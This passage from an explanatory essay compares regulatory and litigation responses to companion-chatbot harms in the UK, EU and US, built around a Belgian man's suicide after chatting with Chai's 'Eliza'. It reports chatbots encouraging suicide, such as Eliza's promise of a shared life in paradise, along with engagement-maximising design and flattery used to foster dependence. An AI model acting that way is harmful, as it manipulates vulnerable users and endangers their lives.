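In October 2025 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, wrote to Ofcom about enforcement of the Act, and she sent a second letter on 12 November. According to Wiggin's *Online chatbots*, she said she was "really worried" about chatbots and promised that the law would be made to cover them if it did not already do so properly. On 18 December Ofcom published its explanation of which chatbots fall outside the Act and said that any change was a matter for government and Parliament.

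Ministers proposed an amendment the following March. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) told the House of Lords that work with Ofcom had shown the Act's "uneven application" to generative AI. The amendment became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The section came into force that day, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. These could bring any internet service capable of generating AI content, including services based abroad, under the Online Safety Act and place illegal-content duties on it.

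Until ministers use the power, the provider of a private companion chatbot has no more duties than it had in 2024. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first. On 9 November, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), by the internet lawyer Graham Smith, still described the extension to AI services as a plan.

Regulations could solve one of the problems in Pierre's case. For the purpose of these regulations, section 248 drops the requirement that illegal content be user-generated, so it would no longer matter whether Chai or a customer had written Eliza. Intent is a harder problem, because the power covers only illegal AI content and the use of AI services for priority offences. Ministers can rewrite the Act's provisions on bots and might try to settle whose state of mind counts, but the government has not said it will.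 Even if every chatbot came under the Act, a reply that encourages suicide without anyone's criminal intent could still fall outside it.

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the regulatory regime, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains. Stephenson Harwood's summary of the finished Act lists a new offence for tools that create fake nude images, but no general offence for unsafe chatbots.

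A second law from April 2026, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, allows ministers to restrict children's access to online services or particular features. In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government's planned curbs were likely to extend to chatbots. These curbs would do little for adults like the man in the Belgian case, who was in his thirties. Yet Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that adults as well as children turn to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 9 per cent of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to.

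### Enforcement so far

Ofcom has announced one investigation of a companion chatbot provider, and it is about pornography. On 15 January 2026 it began investigating Novi Ltd, whose site Joi.com offers AI characters and had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users (Ofcom, 2026). According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), the suspected failings are weak age checks and no proper assessment of whether children could use the service. The case was still open in June 2026. One of the duties at issue applies only to user-to-user services, so Ofcom apparently regards at least this companion site as one.

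Ofcom has fined a generative AI company £50,000 under the Act for failing to check users' ages on its "nudification" site. Ofcom is not known to have fined a companion chatbot provider or opened a case about a chatbot and suicide.

Claire would have had little to gain from complaining to Ofcom. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints and uses them only to judge how well services protect people. The Act can help a bereaved family obtain evidence if the person who died was a child, because Ofcom can order services to preserve the child's data for a coroner, but Pierre was an adult.

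### Objections to a wider Act

One civil liberties concern is that the new power lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament by regulation. Critics say this weakens democratic scrutiny, as Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reports. The UK government replies that chatbots change too quickly to wait for another bill, that it needs to consult before it can write detailed duties, and that both Houses must approve the regulations. That approval is a real but limited check, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as they stand.

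More fundamentally, Smith argues that companies and users should be able to predict what the law requires, and he doubts that amendments can fix an Act whose basic design is flawed. Critics already blame the Act for excessive removal of lawful content, intrusions on privacy and a chilling effect on small forums. Applying it to companion chatbots would strengthen the first two complaints. A provider that cannot tell when a reply is illegal may shut down every conversation about suicide, including those in which a user is looking for help, and it has to monitor intimate conversations to do so. But Chai already stored its users' chats on its server, so monitoring would have used existing records to protect them.

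For industry, the cost and reach of the rules matter most. The government once estimated that 80 per cent of the 25,000 UK providers under the Act were businesses with fewer than ten employees. Smith reports a perception among American politicians that British and EU online safety laws reach too far beyond their borders. The new power lets ministers exempt some kinds of AI service or set thresholds, and they can regulate foreign services only if those services have links with the UK. If an exemption were based on size, the rules might not cover a company like Chai.

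## Why does Europe rely on regulators more than lawsuits?

A regulator's fine would not have compensated Claire. For that, she would have needed to bring a tort suit, in which an injured person or bereaved family seeks money from whoever caused the harm. American families have filed dozens of these suits against chatbot companies since 2024. No European family is known to have sued over a chatbot-linked suicide.

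Europe's reliance on regulators is partly deliberate. The EU put most of its effort into ex ante regulation, in which public authorities enforce duties and bans that apply before any harm occurs. But European courts were unattractive for such lawsuits long before chatbots existed, because awards are small, losing is expensive and companies can withhold most of their documents.

### Garcia and Raine

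Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after using the companion chatbot app Character.AI for ten months. Garcia sued the app's company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology and rehired the founders. Her claims included negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the producer was not careless.

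In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go forward. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) decided what Garcia could try to prove but made no finding about why her son died. The companies had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway allowed the companies to invoke their users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

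She also held that the app was a product where Garcia complained of its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not where Garcia complained of ideas expressed in the conversations. She held that the companies owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. In Pierre's case the line would be hard to draw but not impossible. Chai chose to have its reply-scoring system favour whatever kept people talking, but it didn't choose any particular sentence. Eliza's promise of a shared life in paradise looks much more like content.

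Garcia's case never reached a jury. ABC 17 News reported that she had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

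The other leading case concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he reported having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Chai could have made the same argument about Pierre's earlier distress, but it could hardly have claimed that its chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help.

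In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with 11 other suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, and the families reply that its design choices are product defects. Swift expects the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

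The plaintiffs do not have to be American. One of the 33 suits comes from a father in Lebanon, and a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a US court in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Since Chai is based in Palo Alto, Claire could also have tried suing in the US.

### State attorneys general

American states also sue on the public's behalf. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida's sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in these suits the states mainly accuse the company of false advertising, alleging that it told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states cite failures to discourage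 suicide as examples of harm, and the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

These cases resemble the second Belgian complaint, which also alleged misleading advertising and did not require proving why anyone died. But the Belgian campaigners had to ask a ministry to act, while an attorney general can sue directly.

### Why European families rarely sue

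Europe relies less on lawsuits largely because families there have less to gain financially from suing. A Belgian court can award a widow lost income and a fairly modest sum for grief, but only to compensate her, since punishing the company is a matter for public law. American juries can add punitive damages in product liability cases, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes. European health care and social security also cover some of the losses that push American families to sue.

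In Belgium, the losing party normally pays part of the winner's legal fees, on a fixed scale. Belgian lawyers may agree to a bonus for success, but their fee cannot depend entirely on the result. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, and injury lawyers often charge nothing unless they win, then take a share of the award. A Belgian family with an uncertain case therefore carries much more of the risk than an American one.

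Getting evidence is the other large obstacle. American plaintiffs can demand internal emails, test results and design documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A Belgian judge can order a company to produce a document only if the claimant has solid grounds for believing that it exists and proves something relevant. Claire was unusually fortunate to have the chat logs, but she had no access to Chai's safety tests or to records showing whether Eliza used the scoring system.

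Class actions would have helped little. Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has allowed approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of groups, including over defective products. This works well when thousands of people have paid the same unlawful charge, but each suicide requires separate proof. Most of the American suits are also individual claims, but one judge coordinates them, so dozens of families can share the cost of investigating the same company.

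### What Claire would have had to prove

In 2023 Belgian product liability law followed the EU's 1985 directive, which required Claire to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Death counts as damage, but it was much less certain that Eliza counted as a product, because the directive covers movable things and electricity and doesn't mention software.

Chai would probably have cited a 2021 ruling about an Austrian newspaper. A columnist had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. Claire could have answered that the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as an object, whereas Chai's software is made to produce messages.

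To prove the app was defective, she would have had to show that it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect. De Standaard's test of the app would have helped her.

Proving causation was the greatest difficulty. Belgian law treats something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, even if other causes contributed, so Pierre's two bad years alone would not have defeated the claim. But Claire needed to show with reasonable certainty that he would otherwise have lived. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice allowed judges to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but not to presume either automatically. The psychiatrist's opinion and Pierre's remark about the Bible verse might have supported such an inference, although a court would first have wanted his medical records.

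The replacement, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It would make several of these steps easier for a widow in Claire's position:

| Issue | 1985 directive | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned | Expressly a product, including AI systems |
| Psychological harm | Left largely to national courts | Covered if medically recognised |
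| Company documents | National rules apply | Court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible |
| Defect | Claimant proves it | Presumed if the company withholds evidence or breached mandatory safety rules |
| Cause | Claimant proves it | Presumed if the harm is typical of the defect |

A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that what she is asking the court to presume is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Claire's logs would probably make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure, and if Chai then refused to hand over its safety tests, the court would presume a defect. Causation would still be contested, since Chai could argue that the difficulty lay in Pierre's state of mind, which has little to do with technical complexity,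 and that his fears predated the chatbot.

Information by itself is still not a product under the new directive, so European judges may have to separate a chatbot's design from its content, much as Conway did. Emotional dependence would probably not count as damage without a diagnosis.

Chai's location in California would also have made it harder to sue. Both directives allow claims against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The new one also allows claims against authorised representatives and, if there is neither an importer nor a representative, companies that store and ship products. An app that people download from California may have none of these. App stores are liable only in limited circumstances, for example if they act as distributors and fail to identify the company behind the product. Claire would probably have had to sue Chai in Belgium and then ask a Californian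 court to enforce the judgment.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, while Belgium's progress is unclear. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Apps already on sale stay under the old rules unless the provider substantially modifies them. Because the software changes every few weeks, the parties could argue at length over whether it has been substantially modified.

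In an American wrongful death suit, Claire would have had discovery and the prospect of a jury, but she would still have needed to prove that the chatbot was a substantial cause of Pierre's death. Chai would have argued that his suicide was an independent act and raised the free speech defence. Claire's failure-to-warn claim would also have been weaker than Garcia's. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, but Pierre was an adult, and Claire could not have taken his phone away.

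She is probably too late for any of these claims. The 1985 rules give a claimant three years after learning of the damage, the defect and the producer, and California generally allows two years for wrongful death. The new directive does not apply retroactively to 2023.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second reform for claims based on fault, such as carelessness. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between a company's fault and what its system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Supporters of the withdrawal thought the new product liability rules and the AI Act already placed enough obligations on companies. Axel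 Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that claimants would face different national rules in each country.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped Pierre's widow, Claire, less than its title suggests. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, which exclude most companion chatbots. Its presumption of causation would have linked Chai's carelessness to the messages from its chatbot, Eliza, but Claire would still have had to prove that those messages led to Pierre's death.

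### Italy's action against Replika

Italy is the best test case for what a European regulator can do about a companion chatbot. On 2 February 2023, nearly two months before La Libre published Claire's account, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The order took effect immediately, and the Garante did not have to show that anyone had died.

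In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order on conditions. Luka had to give Italian users a clearer privacy notice and put an age gate on its registration pages, with a waiting period so that a child could not simply enter a new date of birth. It also had to plan better ways to keep minors out.

The Garante imposed the fine in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), 26 months after the first order, and Luka has challenged it in court. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* lists the violations: Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it lacked age checks. When the Garante announced the fine, it said that Luka's age verification was still deficient and that it had opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model.

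The authority acted quickly and forced some changes, but two years later the main one, the age gate, still did not work properly. The fine was for data protection failings, and none of the listed violations concerned how affectionate Replika could be or how it should answer a suicidal user. Pierre, an adult, would have passed the age gate. The same approach in Belgium could have interrupted Chai's service, since the Belgian complainants made similar accusations, but it would not necessarily have changed Eliza's replies.

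### Prevention against compensation

The best argument for regulating before harm occurs is that it can protect people who will never sue. A duty to detect suicidal messages covers every user, including those with no family, no saved logs and no lawyer. In lawsuits, a lawyer paid from the award will prefer a sympathetic victim, clear evidence and a rich defendant, so even a strong case against a firm as small as Chai might not have been worth bringing.

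Supporters of lawsuits can reply that a duty protects nobody if the authorities do not enforce it. The two Belgian complaints have produced no known decision, and Ofcom has announced no case about a chatbot and suicide. A family can sue without a regulator's permission. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), written by Garcia's lawyers, describes the Florida ruling as a clear signal to the industry.

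There is some evidence that lawsuits led companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. Politicians and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Still, Character.AI's change went further than anything Italy obtained from Replika.

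Lawsuits are less open than their supporters suggest. Discovery can force a company to hand over documents, but a settlement may keep them private, and Garcia's case ended before a trial could make them public. Regulators can also demand documents, and they don't need a bereaved plaintiff to do it. Discovery would have mattered more to Claire than publicity, because she needed Chai's records to support her own claim.

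Neither regulation nor litigation is reliably faster. The Garcia case settled after 15 months, while the Raine case has gone about as long without a trial. Italy needed more than two years to impose its fine but could restrict the service immediately. American courts can also act fast in an emergency. In April 2026, about a week after a woman sued, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep her alleged stalker's account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

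Goldman warns that lawsuits like Garcia's could overwhelm the AI industry. He has a point about uncertainty, because a company may not learn what counts as a defect until a jury decides. Europe's rules have a similar problem, because the Commission's guidelines do not make clear when an appealing companion chatbot becomes a manipulative one.

On the evidence in Pierre's case, I think regulation had a better chance than a lawsuit of protecting him. A regulator could have required a crisis referral, though it could not have compensated his family. ArcaMax quotes Haley Hinkle of the children's group Fairplay as saying that the American settlements gave families "some small measure of justice" but must not be treated as an ending.

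### How far the contrast still holds

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots in advance. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol for suicidal users and adds protections for minors.

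Both laws cover adults. Either would have required Chai to have a way to respond when Pierre wrote that he wanted to die, much as De Ketelaere proposed. The EU's AI Act does not state that duty as plainly for companion chatbots used by adults.

California also lets people injured by a breach sue for damages and legal fees. The new EU directive instead links compensation to regulation by requiring courts to presume a product defective when it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. If European judges treat Article 5 as such a rule, a family could use evidence of prohibited manipulation to support its claim, though it would still have to answer the company's arguments about what caused the harm.
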